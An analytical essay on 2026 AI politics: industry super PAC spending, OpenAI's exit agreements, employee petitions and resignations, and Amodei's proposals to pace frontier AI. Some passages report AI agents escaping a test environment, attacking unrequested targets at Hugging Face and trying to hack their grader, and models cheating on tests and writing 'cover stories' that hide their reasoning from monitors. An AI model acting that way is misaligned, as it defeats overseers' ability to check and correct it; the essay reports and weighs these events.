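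Many of the advertisements avoided AI, the issue behind the spending. Fortune (2026) reports that three of the five commercials during one break in a televised debate were about Bores. In the first, Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. The other two came from his supporters. One featured a robotic voice that introduced itself as an AI super PAC funded by "Trump's megadonors", and the other presented him as a champion of the working class. Leading the Future took a similar approach in Republican primaries. In Texas, it promoted Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

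Investors and an OpenAI executive funded the committee that made the "bought and sold" charge, though that does not make the charge false. The timing is a better reason to doubt it. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act before Public First existed, so its money cannot explain why he wanted to regulate AI. A more serious complaint about his support involved another super PAC, DREAM NYC. Transformer reports that a government accountability group saw signs of possibly illegal coordination between that PAC and his campaign.

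Bores's opponents also used his earlier career against him. He had worked for Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies the American immigration authorities, and he says he left because of the company's work for them. Voters could reasonably ask him about his time there. But Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was among Leading the Future's backers, so the network is unlikely to have opposed Bores for working there.

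Lasher won the primary on 23 June. He led by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). He too had campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them.

Leading the Future had therefore spent $8.2 million to replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. State legislators who see what happened to Bores may decide not to sponsor AI bills. Public First wanted to show politicians that they would have help if they took that risk.

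The result did not clearly support either message. Bores lost, but Lasher had been the favourite, and the attacks made Bores nationally known. Brad Carson, who leads Public First's Democratic committee, said he would welcome another such fight because this one had drawn attention to AI safety. Kovacevich replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed", according to an article on Encode AI's website.

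### The results in November

Both networks had strong records in the primaries. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters, according to an article that the Office of Rep. Lieu posted. Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores.

A high success rate is weak evidence of a super PAC's influence, because the PAC can raise its rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives the example of Fairshake, whose candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its overall success rate was still above 90%.

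The AI networks mostly avoided close contests in the general election. A week before the vote, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The table shows the races where *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported a result for one of the two networks. Leading the Future's South Carolina figure comes from later filings.

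| Network | Race | Spending | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading the Future | South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | She lost |
| Leading the Future | North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary | She lost in November |
| Public First | Colorado, 8th district | About $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | He lost |
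| Public First | Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | He lost in November |
| Public First | Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | He won in November |

Public First did slightly better in these races. In Colorado it helped Manny Rutinel, who had campaigned for AI regulation, to unseat Evans. But five races are too few to rank the networks, and Democrats won many close contests that had nothing to do with AI. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

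AI money may even have become a handicap. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) collected many advertisements, including one in which Democrats attacked Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and had an interest in presenting this as a winning message. Sam Altman, who had no such interest, also said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

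### What the spending proves

Political donations are weak evidence of a donor's sincerity, because a company seeking regulatory capture would also pay to help elect friendly legislators. The size of a donation shows how much the donor wants a result, but not why. The sums were also small for these donors. The Brockmans' $25 million is less than 0.1% of Greg Brockman's stake in OpenAI, and Anthropic's $40 million is about 0.06% of its annualised revenue as of August.

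The rules each side spent money to support or oppose are better evidence of its motives. Leading the Future's donors opposed state laws that would impose costs on companies they own or invest in. Self-interest would explain this, but so would a sincere belief that a patchwork of state laws would hold back a valuable technology, and the spending cannot show which motivated them. Anthropic's employees backed the sponsor of a law that applies to Anthropic. Self-interest would explain their support only if the law would hurt Anthropic's rivals more. This is possible, but it requires an extra assumption, so the spending is slight evidence that the employees are sincere.

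Corporate rivalry does not easily explain some gifts. A Google DeepMind employee gave $250,000 to the main Public First super PAC and an OpenAI employee gave $5,000, though neither had an obvious reason to help Anthropic. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending, especially Leading the Future's.

One reader of Transformer's article complained that Public First had backed "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety". A group that wants a law passed needs votes from both parties, so supporting Republicans is not suspicious in itself. Better evidence will come when the members of Congress Public First helped to elect vote on AI bills.

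### Whether one side forced the other to spend

Public First's supporters can argue that they had to spend. Leading the Future raised its money first and made Bores its main target, and a politician facing $8 million of attacks cannot answer them with good arguments alone. If only opponents of regulation spend, legislators learn that supporting regulation is politically dangerous.

This is a good defence of Public First's decision to enter the Bores race. It justifies the amount spent less well, because Bores's supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, although Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher made the contest more even. It is weaker still as a defence of the roughly $10 million that Public First spent on other races. Rogelberg found that, up to June, the two sides had opposed each other directly only in the Bores race. Some of the other spending may have been meant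 to reassure candidates before any attack, but much of it was meant to elect allies.

Kovacevich, whose trade group represents technology companies, thinks Anthropic started the contest, because its lobbying for state laws prompted the creation of Leading the Future. But his argument treats lobbying and election spending as equivalent, though they are different. Anthropic had argued for bills in public, and its opponents could have responded in the same way, but they chose to raise $100 million for elections instead.

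### Speaking for the public

Anthropic supports its case with a poll in which 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. This suggests that Public First's general aim is popular, but it does not give the donors a right to speak for those people, who may want quite different rules. A group that depends on one AI company and anonymous donors is badly placed to claim that it represents the public against the industry. Public First Action could partly answer this objection by naming its donors.

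Leading the Future has an even weaker claim to a mandate, because its preferred policy has less public support and it often campaigned on other subjects. Texans who chose Gober as a "MAGA warrior" did not vote for overriding state AI laws. Candidates who win this way have a right to vote on AI, but neither they nor their donors can say that voters endorsed their position. AI also ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites.

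Anthropic has not always wanted the same policies as Public First Action, the group it funds. In February it praised the group for opposing federal preemption of state laws (their replacement by a federal law) unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic's leaked draft bill in October would have overridden some of those laws in exchange for federal powers that many safety advocates thought too weak. Whether Anthropic broke with the principle depends on whether those powers count as stronger safeguards. Public First Action has good reason to judge that for itself, but it would do so knowing that its largest known donor wrote the bill.

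## Employees who warn from inside and employees who resign

Employees of frontier companies can see tests, incidents and internal arguments that outsiders only hear about. Most also own shares in their employer, and some have signed contracts that restrict what they may say. OpenAI's contracts became widely known in 2024, after Daniel Kokotajlo left the company.

### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

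Kokotajlo, a researcher, resigned because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle highly capable AI responsibly. The company's exit agreement banned departing employees from ever criticising the company, and even from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed these terms in Vox that May, in a report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

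Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to be free to criticise the company later. He estimated that the shares at risk made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI has since said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, so he probably lost nothing. But he expected a heavy loss when he refused, so his refusal is good evidence that he was sincere.

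Sam Altman apologised after Piper's report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity and that he had not known about the clause, according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Gizmodo reports that Vox then obtained documents signed by him and other executives. Jason Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares. Hasnain quotes Kwon admitting that the clause dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. The signatures show that Altman and Kwon put their names to terms that silenced some of the people best placed to warn about the company. They don't prove that Altman lied, because he may have signed them without reading every clause.

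On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and to release people who had already accepted it, unless the company had also agreed not to criticize them, according to NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" had been released, and *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release. As long as some contracts remain in force, outsiders cannot tell whether a silent former employee has no complaints or is barred from voicing them.

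One critic, citing private information, made a similar accusation against Anthropic. He wrote that it had offered at least one employee a significant sum never to criticise it or mention the deal, though he knew of no case in which it had threatened to take away vested equity. Such an offer is less coercive than OpenAI's terms were, because an employee can refuse it without losing anything already earned, but the public hears just as little from anyone who accepts.

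In June 2024 Kokotajlo and a group of other whistleblowers accused OpenAI of putting growth and profit first. He said the company was "recklessly racing" to build AI that could do anything a human can. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* asked what evidence they had left out. Kokotajlo may have left some out because he was still under a confidentiality agreement from when he joined. He could say that he distrusted OpenAI but could not publish everything that had made him distrust it.

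### The July 2026 petition

Two years later, employees could raise an alarm with their employers' approval. After OpenAI models escaped a testing environment in July 2026, more than a thousand people at frontier companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI's improvement without stopping development. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

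akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list posted online on 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The table's last column uses a slightly later count and LinkedIn staff numbers, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Signatories | Share of all signatories | Share of employer's staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
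| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |

Dario Amodei signed the petition, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Mowshowitz noticed that SpaceX's AI division was conspicuously missing. Anthropic said it supported the petition and that its own research had pointed to the same need. OpenAI was a little more guarded, saying that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to government-led work.

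Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, so their signatures are weak evidence of courage. Signing may have taken more courage at companies whose leaders had not signed, and almost a quarter of all signatories withheld their names. The petition also does not show what the 96% or so of staff who did not sign thought. Some must have disagreed, but others may never have seen it or may have preferred to keep quiet.

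The signatories also disagreed among themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for it. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of extinction, complained that the wording was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapse, officials would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it could bring. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but thought this was deliberate and correct, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer senior people. That is probably true, so the long list of names shows support only for the modest request that all the signatories accepted.

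### Coxon's resignation

The list included Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September he resigned in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

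Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Kokotajlo had risked money he had already earned, and Coxon gave up money he would have had by waiting until November. Someone who cared mainly about wealth would have done neither. Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, so he could profit if talk of danger raises the value of AI companies, as some sceptics believe. But according to Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives*, he thinks the world may eventually need a temporary ban on improving models' abilities, which would presumably hurt OpenAI's investors.

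He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what it would do later under pressure, and said that fear of OpenAI and China sometimes seemed excessive inside the company and helped to justify pushing on. His admission that he had seen no such compromise makes him more credible, because someone with a grudge would have been tempted to allege more. It also means that his charge of irresponsibility rests on a prediction and on the decision to race at all.

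Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, for making sure AI far more capable than people does what people intend. Samuel Marks, who also leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), and within days published an essay on slowing frontier AI development.

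Hubinger admitted this about a month before Anthropic was expected to sell shares to the public. Companies don't usually want staff to tell investors that their employer has no plan for the central problem of its business, so this is fairly good evidence that he meant it. But his work gives him some reason to want people to believe that alignment is unsolved, and Amodei agreed with him, which suggests that he ran little risk of losing his job.

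### The suspicion they met

The Associated Press noted the old suspicion that AI companies advertise danger to make their products seem all-powerful, which Coxon had tried to pre-empt by writing that this was not a "marketing stunt" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Gizmodo complained that he had revealed nothing new. Forlini (2026) objected that he had not told people what to do about the danger. That was a fair criticism of his posts, though he had raised the possibility of a temporary ban.

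Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought Coxon was sincere and condemned the personal attacks on him. But he pointed out that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting, and suspected that Coxon had asked safety groups to spread the word. Lambert called this normal practice, not a conspiracy. He was more troubled by the "religious energy" with which people at the companies, especially Anthropic, seemed to work, because he thought it distorted their forecasts. He thinks they overestimate how fast AI will improve itself because they overlook human bottlenecks in research and the models' weak intuition and creativity. He takes cyberattacks and biological risks seriously but considers extinction too unlikely to discuss.

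Lambert also has an interest, because he supports open models and feared that the panic would lead to restrictions on them. But his argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on his good faith, and neither Coxon's sacrifice nor Hubinger's candour rebuts it.

The size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he is right either. His posts passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with much the same message, drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes much of the difference to public anger about data centres, which had grown since Sharma left. He also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the lawyer Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade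 can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the view counts reflect the public's mood rather than the level of risk.

### Doubts about unreleased models

In November more than two dozen people told Axios about wider unease at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

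The sources gave two technical reasons. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating to earn the reward, including by bypassing safeguards. Monitoring is also getting harder. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models show less of it and sometimes write a "cover story" that hides how they reached an answer.

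OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good reply to people who would reserve the strongest models for the companies' own use, because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. But neither company denied that its staff had these doubts, and Anthropic's statement that it "may" slow down commits it to no more than its revised safety policy does.

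The word "many" may mislead readers. Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 employees in July, according to the LinkedIn figures, so even if all of Mills's sources worked there, they would be about one in 600 employees. The sources were unnamed, and alarmed employees have more reason to contact a reporter. The claims about cheating and hidden reasoning are more useful than the number of sources, because an outside evaluator with access to the models could test them.

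### What insiders are good witnesses to

Employees of a frontier company are excellent witnesses to what their colleagues believe and good witnesses to what happened in tests. Their jobs help them much less in estimating the chance of extinction, which depends on technology that nobody has built and on how governments and rivals respond. Coxon wrote, according to Axios, that AI developers sincerely fear their technology could kill everyone this decade. Hubinger and Marks could confirm that people held such fears, but not, in the same way, that the fears were justified.

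Resigning is usually better evidence of sincerity than warning from inside, but employees who stay have better information. Kokotajlo has not worked at OpenAI since 2024, and the models he knew are long out of date. Coxon's knowledge was current in September but is also going out of date quickly. Those who stay know about the latest models and have a lot of money tied to them. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about them, though he suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't. A financial stake should make an insider's reassurance less convincing, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a warning unless the warning would raise the share price.

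Employees who resign can also acquire new interests. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor of the company he had criticised, and Kokotajlo started a non-profit that warns about AI. They also don't all leave over the same danger. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in February 2026 because the company was introducing advertisements to ChatGPT, which had gathered what she called an unprecedented "archive of human candor". Readers who care most about present harms have as much reason to listen to her as to Coxon.

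Employees who warn from inside and those who resign also belong to the same small community. Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei had all signed the July petition, and former employees work at some of the organisations that evaluate the companies. Many of these people read the same arguments, and some joined Anthropic because they already believed them, so even a thousand of them can make the same mistake. If the errors in *n* people's judgments all correlate with one another to degree *r*, their average is only as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judgments. With 1,134 people and an invented correlation of 0.1, that is about 10, and doubling the number of signatures would barely raise it.

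Ten independent judgments from well-informed people would still deserve attention. Opinions from outside the companies are a useful check on them. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when the question specified a loss of human control. Hubinger's estimate is higher and covers only a decade, but it isn't very different from those outside opinions.

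### Staying to influence a company

According to The Algorithmic Bridge, some employees who fear AI stay because they think the companies would build it less safely without them. Staying lets them study models that outsiders cannot, object to decisions before the company acts on them, and tell the public when something goes wrong. Nolan reports that the July petition was part of the reason OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. Yet on 28 August, a month after the petition, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model.

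OpenAI's superalignment team is a discouraging precedent. In 2023 the company promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. About a year later both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Leike, had left and OpenAI had disbanded it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Another member, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says that OpenAI fired him after he took a memo about weak security to the board, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. The company said it fired him for leaking information. Aschenbrenner has an obvious interest in being believed, but even the suspicion that he is right would discourage other employees from going to the board.

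The case for staying also depends on the job. If a safety researcher resigns, the company may replace them with somebody less careful, or with nobody. Coxon's work was to make models more capable, so by staying he would have added to the danger he feared, and it is harder to see what influence he would have had in return. The argument that somebody else would do the work anyway resembles Anthropic's case against pausing alone and has the same weakness. If all of a company's worried employees accept that argument, the company never has to find out whether it could manage without them.

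Employees have more power when they act together, as OpenAI's staff did after Altman's dismissal in 2023. They used that power to restore him as chief executive, not to slow down a model's development, but AI companies still depend on scarce researchers. Coxon asked his former colleagues to "call for different conditions", not simply to quit. They can do that while keeping their jobs, and the call would carry more weight if they named the conditions and said they would leave if the company refused.

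## The September 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. In July he had signed a petition asking for the means to pace AI development, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that it was time to use them. Within nine hours the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division had publicly agreed with him, though they committed to little.

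### The three steps

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and he feared it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

His second reason was the incident at Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to, and had tried to hack into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR, the outside evaluator, had investigated the incident, so readers don't have to rely on Amodei's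 word for what happened, but his forecast depends on his judgment of how fast capabilities will grow.

He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believed that an extra year or two of this research could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models during that period, but slowly enough to make each one safe.

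His plan had three steps:

1. *Embedded evaluators*: each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. *Coordination among democracies*: frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
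3. *Global coordination*: the United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, as far as they can verify compliance.

On the day Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic had committed itself only to the first step, letting outside evaluators watch the company. Evaluators can confirm that a company is slowing down, but their presence doesn't slow it, and Amodei had not promised to delay anything.

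### What the other leaders endorsed

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied first, with "Dario is right". This was a surprise because his AI division had been absent from the July petition, although Musk himself had signed the 2023 call for a pause. His reply did not commit him to any of the proposed steps.

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", which endorses the aim but not any particular way of reaching it. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but that "the details need working through". *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) adds that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models, so Huang had an interest in a fast pace.

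Agreeing with an essay is easy, and the industry had reasons to do it that month. The midterm elections were 51 days away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that any of these companies would slow down. They may still have some effect, because a leader who has publicly called for pacing will find it more embarrassing to fight a law that requires it.

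Altman announced one step that OpenAI would take without waiting for a government or a competitor. In an interview released the same day, he said the company would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. Staying private spares OpenAI some shareholder pressure and postpones a large payday for its stockholders. But it doesn't slow the development of any model, including the much more powerful one that OpenAI had begun training two weeks earlier. Companies also postpone share sales for ordinary financial reasons, so the decision is only modest evidence that Altman would accept a slower pace.

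### The replies

The White House rejected the proposal. Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that the Trump administration had pushed back, and Parekh recalls that Washington called it a hoax. If "hoax" means that the danger is invented, the Hugging Face incident is good evidence against that, because OpenAI disclosed it against its own interest. But the administration's refusal mattered more than anyone else's, since the second and third steps need the government. Its position later softened. By the end of November, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an accord recommending embedded evaluators.

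David Sacks gave a more detailed answer, telling the companies to go ahead and slow down. He had left the post of AI and crypto czar in March and now chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks wrote that the companies were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or for an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm done by faulty products. He also questioned METR's independence.

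Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without requiring a new agency, but it works best when the company can afford to pay for the harm. If a disaster is already bad enough to bankrupt the company, one ten times worse would cost its owners nothing more. A botnet of the kind Amodei described could do more damage than most companies could pay for, and nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed most people.

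Gavin Baker's objection, that he didn't want a few people in control of intelligence, applies most strongly to the second step. Companies that agreed on how fast AI may improve would together have a power that none has alone. Much the same objection applies to the present arrangement, because a few executives already set the pace by competing, and nobody else has a say. A limit set by Congress would do more to answer Baker's objection than one the companies negotiated among themselves, though an investor who distrusts concentrated power might not want Congress to have it either.

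Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, thought Amodei was the wrong person to make the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepted that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. But Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, was describing a potential market of $30 trillion, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He also rejected the comparison between embedded evaluators and supervisors inside banks, because the government requires banks to admit their supervisors and can punish banks heavily.

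Karpf is right about the banks and that a company shouldn't design its own restraints, but he goes too far in claiming that every proposal benefits Anthropic. A limit on the most advanced models holds back the leading company, while its rivals can keep catching up until they reach the limit. But if every company near the front must slow down, the leader also has less reason to fear being overtaken. Which effect is larger depends on how legislators write the rule, and that is a good reason not to let Anthropic draft it.

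Anthropic did go public in November, which supports Karpf's view of its priorities. Altman did better by the same test, although Karpf trusts him less.

Karpf also cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. She pointed out that the commission could much more aggressively use its existing powers and hold AI companies liable for harm. Officials could start immediately, and AI companies would not help write the rules. The commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so its powers suit cases where a chatbot harms its users or a company misleads customers about its safeguards. They are much less suited to an unreleased model, because no customer has bought it. Khan and Sacks both think existing law can do more than the companies admit, but Khan wants a regulator to enforce it more aggressively, while Sacks mentioned liability as a reason not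 to have an approval process.

### Acting alone and acting together

Anthropic had argued before September that one company could achieve little by pausing alone. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) reports the company's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing.

If competitors keep working at their old speed, a pause by the leading company delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the length of the company's lead, whichever is shorter. For example, if the company is three months ahead and stops for a year, its closest competitor has an equally good model after three months and carries on from there, so the frontier is delayed by three months rather than twelve.

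Amodei said that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company can therefore delay the frontier by a few months at most. All the American companies together can delay it by up to a year, and any longer delay requires China to slow down too. The three steps follow this order. Amodei accepted the limit on the second step, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if democracies slowed by more than their lead over China.

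Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, but by his own figures the American lead is a year at best. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China might lengthen the lead, and he supports three bills that would tighten them. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo started after leaving OpenAI, doubts that even two years would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the race allowed.

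The arithmetic leaves out how a pause might change other people's behaviour. Competitors who feel less pressure may also slow down, and legislators may notice that a leading company survived a delay. But a competitor could equally see an opportunity and speed up.

Antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to slow down together, because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition among themselves. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to improve their products more slowly, their customers would get worse products than they would under competition. A safety motive might not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

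Antitrust law lets each company slow down on its own, publish its safety research, and ask Congress to impose the same limit on everyone. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggest a way to organise safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. They have a point, because companies would not need an exemption to obey a limit set by Congress. An exemption would matter mainly if Congress failed to act and the companies had to set the limit themselves. It would then be risky, since executives meeting to discuss the pace of training could also fix prices or find ways to keep newcomers out. A safer exemption would cover only the pace of training and require a government official to approve each agreement.

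### Sacks's challenge as a test of sincerity

In his reply, Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or else an election-season "psyop". He had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in October 2025, but this time he said what would change his mind.

Sacks's dare was reasonable, because people who say that a race could end in disaster should be willing to give something up to prevent it. But a refusal would not justify the conclusion he planned to draw. A sincere company may believe that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful competitor, and so refuse the dare while still wanting a law that slowed everybody. Similarly, a factory owner who won't buy expensive filters alone may honestly support a rule that makes every factory buy them.

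Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of sincere companies would slow down alone, and that 10% of self-interested ones would do so for the publicity. If a company slows down, the odds that it is sincere rise fourfold. If it doesn't, they fall to two thirds of what they were (60/90). With these numbers, slowing down is stronger evidence for a company's sincerity than not slowing down is against it. Not slowing down is only weak evidence of insincerity, far from the proof that Sacks took it to be.

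Sacks also made the test harder to pass by telling the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence while refusing the legal protection that such an agreement might need. He may have meant only that each company should decide for itself. He had also spent much of that Saturday arguing that slowing down would let America's adversaries catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he thought was bad for the country.

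The dare is fairer when it concerns precautions that work whatever a company's competitors do, such as strengthening its security, moving staff to safety work or holding back its newest model. If Anthropic had taken none of these precautions while campaigning for a law, Sacks would have had a strong case.

### The November principles

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It proposed a federal law, based on five principles, for companies at or near the frontier. The table compares these principles with what Anthropic was already doing.

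| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does without a law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes a risk report every three to six months |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or by testers it licenses, with government power to block a release, internal use or training | Has paused the general release of new frontier models by its own decision |
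| Embedded evaluators | Access much like an employee's at every frontier company | Has begun to work with embedded evaluators |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | Waits 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed its next training run by at least six weeks |

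The speed limit is the newest idea. Amodei could not sensibly propose banning all use of AI in building AI, because AI companies have for years used their models for chores such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model could design its successor, which would design the next one, with no human involved or even understanding what was happening. He thinks models may soon be able to do this and that no company should let them.

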